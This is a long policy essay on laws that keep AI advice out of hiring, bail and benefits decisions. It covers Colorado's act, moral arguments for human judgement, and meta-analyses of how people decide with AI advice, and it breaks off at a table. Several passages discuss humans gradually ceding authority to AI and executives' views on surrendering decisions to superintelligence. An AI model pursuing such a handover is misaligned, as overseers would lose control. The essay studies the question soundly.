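Colorado's strictest limit on AI help applies after a rejected applicant asks for a human review. The act requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, who considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The adopted rules give the employer 45 days to finish the review. According to Staney, they also provide that AI "may not assist" in it. This makes the review a reserved decision, although a person may use AI when making the original rejection.

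The ban may not cover every AI tool. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* described the August version as a ban on using ADMT, and the act's definition of that term excludes some tools that only summarise, translate or organise information. If the adopted rule uses the term in the same way, a reviewer might be allowed to read an AI summary of the applicant's file.

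The reviewer gets no new help from the AI, but she may know what it recommended the first time. The act requires that she have enough information to understand the main factors behind its output, and a low score could influence her just as it may have influenced the first manager. Colorado could have prevented this by requiring the original output to be hidden until she had recorded her own view.

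In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to drop the ban when it appeared in the August draft. Crenshaw argued that reviews without AI could be extremely slow and costly for companies with thousands of adverse decisions, and that reviewers should be able to use tools that assist their independent judgement. The cost is real, but a review that relied on the same software as the original decision could easily repeat the original mistake. A different tool might be more useful, such as one that searches the file for evidence that the first decision was wrong, but the ban appears to rule that out too.

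The Chamber had a stronger case against a line in the August draft that treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This implied that upholding a decision was a sign that the review was not. But if the original decisions were mostly sound, honest reviewers would uphold most of them. An employer could also make its reviews look thorough by reversing a few rejections for jobs it was struggling to fill.

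### The hold on enforcement

Nobody knows yet how this will work in practice. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado in April 2026 over the 2024 law that the new act replaced (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April, Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to a stay of enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

The stay dates from before the governor signed the new act, but Mills and Staney describe it as suspending enforcement of that act too. Staney wrote on 3 December that the stay lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, so the act may take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. The rules had been adopted at that time but were not yet final.

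Enforcement would be limited even without the lawsuit. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and he must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. According to the Chamber's October comments, his office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

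### AI use that nobody discloses

Every threshold so far depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved. Two American court rulings show that this knowledge can be missing. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. In October they explained to Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

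Neals had already forbidden staff to use generative AI for legal research or drafting, but even this strictest kind of rule did not prevent the breach. Lawyers in the case exposed the problem by checking the quotations. If the intern had used ChatGPT just as much but received accurate quotations, the lawyers would have found nothing wrong. Errors reveal only some breaches of a ban on AI help, and they will reveal a smaller share as models make fewer obvious errors.

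Similarly, an employer cannot tell a dismissed worker that a manager consulted a chatbot if the manager never mentioned it. Colorado's act also does not specify whether a manager's private use of ChatGPT counts as use by the company.

That use may fall outside the act. The act exempts technology that answers people's questions in ordinary language if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for a covered decision and its terms of use prohibit that purpose. If a manager asks such a chatbot which of two employees to dismiss, it is unclear whether her intention defeats the exemption. In its September comments, the Chamber complained that the wording creates substantial uncertainty for the makers of general-purpose chatbots. That uncertainty matters at least as much to the employee, who might get an explanation if the company had bought a ranking tool but not if her manager had asked a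 chatbot.

A company can reduce the problem by providing an approved assistant that records each question. But a manager who knows about the records and wants to hide what she is doing can use her own phone.

### What logs can prove

When the software is official, the employer can log what the manager did with it. Colorado's act requires employers to keep compliance records for at least three years, but its examples are version numbers, changelogs and documentation of changes. Such records help establish what the software was but provide little evidence of whether anyone thought about its output.

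The August draft of the rules went further and would have required companies to record, for each human review, who the reviewer was, what training and evidence the reviewer had, and why the reviewer reached that result. The Chamber objected that these records could be used against companies in later lawsuits. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill called for records of what reviewers had actually considered. The Chamber's objection partly supports Thornhill's proposal, because records that could never be used against a company would do little to help the people it rejected.

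Review times can be strong evidence that nobody read a file. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records, even if they had the authority to disagree with the software.

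A long review time proves much less than a short one. A manager can leave a CV open while she answers emails, and she has a reason to do so once she knows that her employer treats any review under two minutes as suspicious. Software could require her to scroll to the end or type an explanation, but she could scroll without reading and have a chatbot write the explanation.

Override rates, which measure how often people depart from the AI's recommendation, are harder to interpret. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could change the result. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors and belief that the software was objective. Those explanations make the low rate worrying.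 But the same rate could be reasonable if the software were almost always right, so an investigator would also need to know how often the clerks should have disagreed.

Colorado's rules count a departure from the AI's output as evidence of independence, which could tempt employers to manipulate how often their managers reject its recommendations. An employer could tell managers to reject one recommendation in twenty, and they would naturally choose cases where it made little difference, such as swapping the eighth applicant for the ninth. Some applicants would lose interviews just so the employer had evidence of independence. A regulator would learn more by examining which recommendations managers rejected, and why, than by only counting the rejections.

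A judgement that the manager files before she sees the AI's output is probably the hardest record to fake. The software could withhold its ranking until she had submitted eight names with reasons, then log every change she made. Investigators could compare her two lists to see how much the ranking had changed her choices, which no record made afterwards can show as directly. They would still have to trust that she had not put the same two hundred CVs into a chatbot at home.

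## What are the reasons for and against keeping AI out of a decision?

Suppose an employer tests its CV software for five years and finds that it picks better candidates than any of the employer's managers. Some objections to the software, such as the worry that managers will copy its mistakes, would no longer hold, but objections about who is entitled to judge an applicant and who must answer for the result would remain.

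A legislature needs to know whether it is restricting AI because the software makes mistakes or because people have a right to a human judge. Evidence about the software's accuracy can refute the first reason, but the second needs a moral argument. Most of the moral arguments are about machines that replace human judges, and applying them to a judge who only reads an AI's advice requires further argument.

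### A judge who could be judged

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) call this role-reversibility. They argue that it gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. They count it among the best reasons for keeping criminal juries, although it was not the historical reason for creating them. They suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

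Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) went further in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that some judgments should stay human even if machines' decisions had better consequences by every measure. They wrote that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. An AI can recommend a lighter sentence, so their claim presumably depends on who shows the leniency and why.

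Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve differently. If the aim is to stop judges being careless with other people's liberty, for instance, strict audits and easy appeals might be enough. That reply will not persuade someone who values being judged by an equal for its own sake, as many people value having a vote. A more awkward problem for the role-reversibility argument is that human judges often have little to fear from their own rulings. For example, a well-paid judge who orders an eviction is very unlikely to be evicted.

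Even if the argument is sound, it gives little reason to rule out advice from AI. A juror who reads an AI's summary of the evidence is still subject to the criminal law herself. A judge who has seen a high risk score can still show mercy. The score might make her less willing to, but that is a prediction about how judges behave, which an experiment could test.

### A right to a human decision

The GDPR's Article 22 is the best-known attempt to turn this intuition into a legal right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, illustrates the appeal of such a right with a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

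Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, nevertheless concludes that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision. Even defining the right is difficult. People design a model, select its training data and maintain it, so no decision is fully automated. The right makes sense only as a demand that a person exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. Its supporters then have to explain why judgement at that point matters more than judgement during the design.

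Huq argues that accuracy does not explain why AI should be kept out of a decision, because machines often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks that both can do. He also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part personally. American law protects a criminal defendant's choice of lawyer, but a defendant who lets a lawyer speak for him has mostly given up taking part himself. The wish to be treated as an individual looks like a more promising reason, but human officials can also rely on crude generalisations, and a machine can be given evidence about a particular person.

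Huq does see a limited problem when a decision depends on what somebody did in the past. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its absent owner can guess that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can see it. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief would have changed if the screen had been green. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's guess would not deter anyone, because the evidence would be the same whatever they did. Huq thinks bail and parole mostly escape this objection because they involve predicting what people will do. The EU's ban on predicting crimes from profiles alone reflects a different view, that a prediction can wrong a person who has done nothing.

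Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the defendants given a 20% chance of missing court do miss it. Calibration is measured across many decisions, so a calibrated system could still be wrong about Catherine Taylor. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual's right to challenge a particular decision, which would have been more useful to her.

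Other lawyers have also grown doubtful about a right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency. Shany (2023) considers it as a candidate for a new human right and asks whether its supporters have offered what supporters of earlier rights did, including a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Political support may not last, because the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests.

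This right does not restrict most advice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, but judges there may still consider the score. Advice can still affect a person's interest in taking part in the decision. A job applicant can explain a career gap to a manager at interview, but he cannot respond to a score he doesn't know about. Disclosing the score would meet that objection without banning its use.

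### Democratic authority

One objection to letting a language model draft a bill is that voters cannot remove it as they can a legislator. The same is true of the civil servants who advise ministers, yet few people think this makes ministers' decisions illegitimate. Legitimacy depends on whether someone answerable to the public can reject the advice. On this view, AI advice becomes a problem when the minister can no longer assess it or would not dare to refuse it.

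Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people could lose influence as voters, consumers and workers, even if society never chooses this and no AI system tries to seize power. This is one of the few moral arguments against relying heavily on AI advice even when all the advice is good. But the danger comes from the combined effect of many institutions, so the argument gives little guidance on whether one manager may look at one AI ranking.

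Huq mentions that requiring a person to take part limits state power, because each use of the power becomes more expensive and officials use it less. That might be welcome for lethal drones, his example, but much less so for approving benefits. The point also applies to AI that only gives advice, because software that lets one detective screen a thousand people a day increases police power even if she makes every decision herself.

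### Giving reasons and answering for them

Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. Nevada wanted to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

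A ruling should tell the claimant why she lost, and the referee should be able to defend those reasons. The referee could hardly read the transcript in five minutes, so the reasons would be hers only in that she had signed them. Investigating only her disagreements with the AI would also give her a motive to sign. Unlike the argument from role-reversibility, this objection applies directly to AI advice, since the referee would still formally make every decision.

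In reply to the general argument, Huq says that human reasons are no easier to inspect. Nobody has direct access to another person's thinking, whereas the designers of a machine-learning tool settle their reasons in advance and cannot easily adjust them later to suit a result. This is less convincing for a language model, because its designers have probably never considered how to weigh the evidence in a Nevada benefits claim. Judges also commonly sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and courts do not treat those opinions as void.

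But a judge can question her clerk and spend a day on the draft. A Nevada referee who had a day to review an AI's draft could probably answer for it too. The duty to give reasons is therefore a better argument for a minimum review time, or for requiring referees to write their own reasons, than for banning all AI help. Under either rule, a referee could still ask an AI to search the transcript for evidence she had missed.

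### Predictions of harm

The other main arguments for restriction rest on predictions that AI help will cause some harm. Evidence could show that any of these predictions is false, at least for a particular kind of decision.

The most familiar prediction is that people will defer to AI too much. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was not yet strong evidence of this for machine learning, and researchers have since run many experiments on it. To defeat the argument, a study would have to show that people in ordinary working conditions make fewer or less serious mistakes with the AI than without it, even if they sometimes copy its mistakes. A doctor who copies two wrong diagnoses from the tool but avoids ten of her own is safer with it, provided the two are not much more dangerous than the ten.

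Another worry is that the person will take the blame for a system she cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had shaped the situation they suddenly had to handle.

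The Nevada referee would be in a similar position, because the department could question her if she disagreed with the software and blame her if she signed a bad ruling. This worry could be refuted by records of lawsuits and disciplinary cases if they showed that employers and software makers are held responsible for the failures they could have prevented. If the worry is justified, it counts against laws that merely require a human signature at least as much as it counts against AI. A legislature could respond by giving the referee real control over the ruling or by making whoever has that control liable.

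A widely used model could also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same model, it could be one in five. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that arbitrary rejections become a serious moral problem when they shut a person out of opportunities across a whole field.

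Human mistakes are not independent either, since managers at all ten employers may share a prejudice against foreign names. The argument holds only if applicants wrongly rejected by one employer are more likely to be wrongly rejected by others when employers share a model than when managers decide unaided. Even then, employers could use different models, so a complete ban might be unnecessary.

Some people fear that professionals who use AI will lose their skills. A study could count against this by showing that doctors who had used AI for a year performed as well without it as similar doctors who had never used it. Trainees would need a separate study, because they might never acquire the skill. Even a real decline is not always a reason to restrict AI. Few people mind that accountants have become worse at long division, but a doctor's skill still matters if the hospital relies on her to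 catch the AI's mistakes or to work when the system is down.

The last of these arguments is that systems that predict individuals' futures often fail at what they are meant to do. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make this case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) about systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and make decisions about the person based on that prediction. The data may measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. A model trained on one population may fail on another. Even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. For example, a defendant who is likely to miss court might need a text reminder more than jail.

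Some life outcomes may be hard to predict. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict outcomes such as evictions and children's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. This does not prove judges should ignore risk scores, because a judge setting bail must also make a prediction, and hers may be even less accurate than the score.

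To refute the argument as it applies to a particular tool, its makers would have to show that the tool predicts the outcome that matters among the people it is used on, and that decisions turn out better with its predictions than without them. The argument is no reason to ban AI translation or legal research, so it fits India's draft court rules fairly well.

### The case against restriction

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *The Law of AI for Good* that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard, focusing on its failures while treating human decisions as the ideal. But people discriminate, get tired and make simple mistakes, and different judges can treat similar defendants very differently. If a hiring tool is biased, an employer still needs to know whether its managers are more biased without it.

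In *The Case for Automation Rights*, Lobel proposes comparing AI and people on factors including accuracy, cost, access, how easily someone can trace an error, and the protection of rights. Where AI clearly does better, she proposes that people should sometimes have a right to demand it and institutions a duty to use it. Her examples include driverless cars and medical diagnosis. She finds it paradoxical that current proposals tend to require more human involvement as the stakes rise, even where evidence suggests that AI would be safer.

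Lobel's demand for a comparison is reasonable, but her conclusion is harder to apply to advice. A driverless car works without a driver, and regulators can count its crashes. Evidence that an AI diagnoses better than a doctor does not show that the doctor will do better with the AI, because she may overrule it when it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. Applied consistently, Lobel's argument may therefore favour letting the AI decide over letting it advise, but many laws on serious decisions forbid letting the AI decide.

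In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the inference that machines would decide better because people decide badly. They argue that it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. This objection is much stronger against replacing a judge with AI than against giving a judge an AI-generated score, since the judge can still weigh whatever the score leaves out.

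Restrictions can also slow decisions, which can be serious for the people waiting. A claimant with no income may suffer more from a long queue than from a slightly higher risk of error, even though Nevada's five-minute rulings look careless to a claimant who loses. Lobel counts ignoring scarcity among the common fallacies about AI. The fair comparison may be between an AI-assisted decision this week and an unaided one in three months.

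Giving up a useful AI tool can do harm, as it did in Flint, Michigan. According to Huq, the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 it stopped using the tool under pressure from the community and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The community had more say over where crews dug, but the crews spent time digging up sound pipes when they could have been replacing dangerous ones.

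A restriction may also protect a profession more than the public. Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, points out that medical licensing boards and state bars consist of professionals who may not want to compete with AI. These bodies can keep out a service that performs as well as their members, because software cannot hold a licence. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes that whatever is legal for a person should generally be legal for an AI.

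That principle is too simple, because a popular product can affect thousands of offices and so do more harm than a biased manager, who affects one. The suspicion that professions support restrictions to protect their jobs is fair, and Illinois officials openly gave therapists' jobs as one reason for the state's law. But professionals also know a lot about how tools fail in practice, so a legislature would be unwise to ignore them. It could ask them what evidence would persuade them to support lifting the restriction. If no evidence would, they need to defend the restriction on moral grounds.

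### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

Leaders of the companies building the most capable AI have recently argued in public about handing decisions to it. In an October 2026 lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. In November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which he presented as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

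A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken in favor of human control, without naming Anthropic.

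Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he distinguished governing society from completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. But he also accepted that society might need to limit how independently AI builds more powerful AI, and to slow some uses to protect jobs.

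The public positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its first report. All these executives run companies that sell automation, so they have commercial as well as sincere reasons to reassure the public.

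Amodei's distinction is clear for a driverless car and for a parliament, but many decisions that laws reserve for people fall between the two. Setting bail involves the task of estimating whether the defendant will come back to court, but it is also an act of government, because the state may lock up someone whom no court has convicted. A judge could leave the estimate to an AI and still decide how much risk justifies jail. Risk scores are roughly meant for this use, and the executives' argument about handing decisions over does not settle whether a judge should see one.

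### What changes as AI improves

Suppose judges setting bail make 30 mistakes in every hundred cases on their own and 25 with an AI's advice. Banning the advice would then lead to five more mistakes per hundred cases. If a better model reduced the 25 mistakes to 10, the same ban would lead to 20 more. The argument for restricting AI on grounds of accuracy therefore gets weaker as models improve, as long as judges use the advice well.

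Some of the predicted harms could grow as models improve. Judges who rarely see the AI make a mistake may stop looking for one, and they may lose skills faster because they have less reason to use them. Ministers may also find a more capable model's advice harder to assess, which could make the worry about democratic authority more pressing.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument does not depend on how accurate AI is, because even the most accurate AI imaginable could not stand trial. Greater accuracy also would not let a referee answer for reasons she had not considered. A legislature could reasonably keep AI out of bail hearings on such grounds, just as a country may keep juries without proof that they are more accurate than judges. But in this example, the legislature would now have to accept 20 extra mistakes in every hundred cases, up from five.

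## Do people decide better with AI advice?

How many extra mistakes a ban on AI advice would cause depends on how well people decide with and without it. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people decide better with AI's help than without it, but that people and AI together do not outperform whichever is better alone.

### The average of 420 papers

AI agents update the review as new studies appear. They search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the results and recalculate the averages, following a plan the researchers registered in advance. The agents began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers.

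Each paper had to report an experiment in which people worked with generative AI, such as a chatbot, and measure how well people did the same task without it. The tasks and measures varied widely, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Across 1,955 of these effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people without it by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

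Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This figure is less certain than the other because it rests on 54 experiments instead of 451. When the researchers left out eight unusual experiments, the gap shrank to −0.20.

The gain over people deciding alone may be somewhat exaggerated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. However, another statistical check found no sign of missing studies.

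Results also varied greatly between experiments. About 93% of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance differences in who took part, so the average tells us little about any one hiring tool. The average also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, so some of the gain is unrelated to whether people decided correctly.

The automation could have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the extracted data. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake.

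More seriously for lawmakers, the review excludes simple predictive models, and so probably most of the risk scores that judges see. The same researchers' earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is more useful for those. It analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. About 85% of the effect sizes concerned decisions. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held through a large change in the technology.

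### What goes with better results

How good the person and the AI are on their own seems to matter most. One set of experiments in the 2024 review used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

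The 2024 review found that people and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone when that was the person (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). The newer review found that people gained a lot from a stronger AI, but not from a weaker one. The reviews therefore disagree about whether a weaker AI helps, even though both compared people using AI with people working alone in that case. The 2024 gain may not hold for generative AI, or the newer review's 54 experiments may be too few to detect it.

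The kind of task matters too. In the 2024 review, people with AI fell short by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among set options. They came out ahead by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Most decisions that laws reserve for people involve choosing among options, although drafting the reasons for them does not.

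In the 2026 review, results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. For example, software might check that each applicant holds the required licence while the manager judges the interviews. A law that allows AI at one stage and bars it at another also divides the work, but it will improve decisions only if it assigns each stage to whichever is better at it.

People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, which was not true in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. They tested each feature separately, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using a better AI.

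### How advice can help and still lose to the AI

Suppose a benefits officer decides 1,000 claims, and each claimant either qualifies or does not. The officer alone is right about 800, and the AI alone is right about 900. If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 720 claims, only the AI is right about 180, only the officer is right about 80, and both are wrong about 20.

When the two agree, she keeps the shared answer. Suppose that when they disagree, she adopts the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. She then gains 108 correct answers from the AI and keeps 48 of her own. Adding the 720 cases that both get right brings her total to 876, which is 76 more than she gets alone and 24 fewer than the AI gets alone.

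The difference of 24 comes from her overrides. She rejected the AI's answer 120 times, rightly in 48 cases and wrongly in 72. To pass 900, she would need more right overrides than wrong ones. She could do this by adopting fewer than 10% of the AI's wrong answers while still adopting 60% of its correct ones, or by adopting more than about 73% of its correct answers while still adopting 40% of its wrong ones.

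If she cannot tell when the AI is right, trusting it more can get her to 900 at most, which she would reach by always following it. If she settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, she would get 850. An officer who cannot judge the advice can still do better with it than alone, as long as the AI is better than she is, so augmentation is weak evidence that people are reviewing the AI's output well.

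The 60% and 40% are invented, but experiments have measured something similar. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84% of the AI's correct predictions but gave the right answer in only 16% of the cases where it was wrong. For participants who saw the AI's estimated probabilities, the figures were 76% and 38%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. These rates also include cases where the participant would have given the same answer as the AI anyway, so they aren't directly comparable with the officer's.

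It is also generous to assume that the officer and the AI make independent mistakes. If they did, and she could always tell who was right, she would get 980 claims right, missing only the 20 that both got wrong. But they read the same files and may get the same claims wrong. If 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes were also hers, she would get only 920 right, even with perfect judgement about when to trust it.

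### When a person with AI beats both

The rule about overrides holds generally. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers people who always keep an answer they share with the AI. It proves that synergy occurs exactly when these people are right more often than wrong both when they override the AI and when they disagree at first but accept its answer. The officer meets the condition when she accepts the AI's answer (108 right, 32 wrong) but not when she overrides it (48 right, 72 wrong). If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, it is enough that the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

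Campagner and his co-authors applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data, some of which used a simulated AI. Clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three of the seven sets, all of which had clinicians who were slightly more accurate alone than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians who overrode it were wrong more often than right. For instance, when radiologists reading knee scans kept their own diagnosis over the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

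In all four failures, clinicians who had started with a wrong diagnosis usually kept it even though the AI offered the right one. The radiologists adopted the AI's correct answer in only 46 of 284 such cases. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the clinicians did worse than the AI because they trusted it too little. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made clinicians less willing to change it, which matters for laws that would require that order. However, the three successes used the same order.

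Following whichever party is more confident, the person or the AI, can in some circumstances produce worse decisions than the less accurate party would make alone, even when both parties' confidence is calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that this is true of any fixed rule for combining the two levels of confidence, unless the rule always follows the same party, except perhaps when the other is completely certain.

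The reason is that the same level of confidence can correspond to a different accuracy when the other party disagrees. An officer who is right about 80% of the claims she feels 80% sure of might be right about only half of those where the AI contradicts her. The theorem shows that combining judgements is not guaranteed to succeed without more information, but it does not show that combining them usually fails. The officer needs to know who tends to be right when she and the AI disagree, and about which kinds of claim. She would not learn this from the accuracy figures if a law made vendors publish them for their software.

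Some people who receive AI advice seem to make more accurate decisions than the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, though some of them may have done so by chance. The share was lower among participants who also saw explanations written to persuade them.

### Learning when to trust the AI

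When people disagree with an AI, they can learn whom to trust if they are told afterwards who was right, but few experiments include this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers covered by the 2024 review. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, without letting them practise or showing them the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that received feedback after each case.

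Groups with feedback showed slight synergy on average (g = 0.12) and groups without it showed slightly negative synergy (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of these studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. If Berger and colleagues are right, the usual experiment underestimates what people could achieve with an AI they knew well.

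A more recent experiment did assign feedback at random. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss four reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The chatbot then argued against an answer the student had confidently got right. Among students who had received feedback, the chatbot with the bad record persuaded 21% and the one with the good record 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

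Feedback protected students from an unreliable chatbot, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept a mistake from a reliable one. They had learned how reliable the chatbot was overall, but not how to tell when it was wrong. Four questions may be too few to learn that, and many real decisions provide even less feedback. For example, a manager rarely finds out how the applicants she rejected would have performed.

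Explanations do not reliably help people spot an AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more accurate, but mainly because they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The benefits officer could improve in the same way. If explanations led her to adopt 70% of the AI's correct answers instead of 60%, and 50% of its wrong answers instead of 40%, she would get 886 claims right instead of 876. But she would be no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and she would accept eight more of them.

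### Which comparison the law should use

Whether 876 correct decisions is a good result depends on the alternative. If the law allows the AI to decide alone, removing the officer would mean another 24 claims are decided correctly. If a person must decide, the relevant measure is augmentation, as Vaccaro and colleagues also noted in 2024, and forbidding the advice would reduce the officer's correct decisions to 800.

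The table varies the two parties' accuracy, assuming that their mistakes stay independent and the officer keeps her 60% and 40% habits.

| Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with AI | Effect of banning the advice if a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
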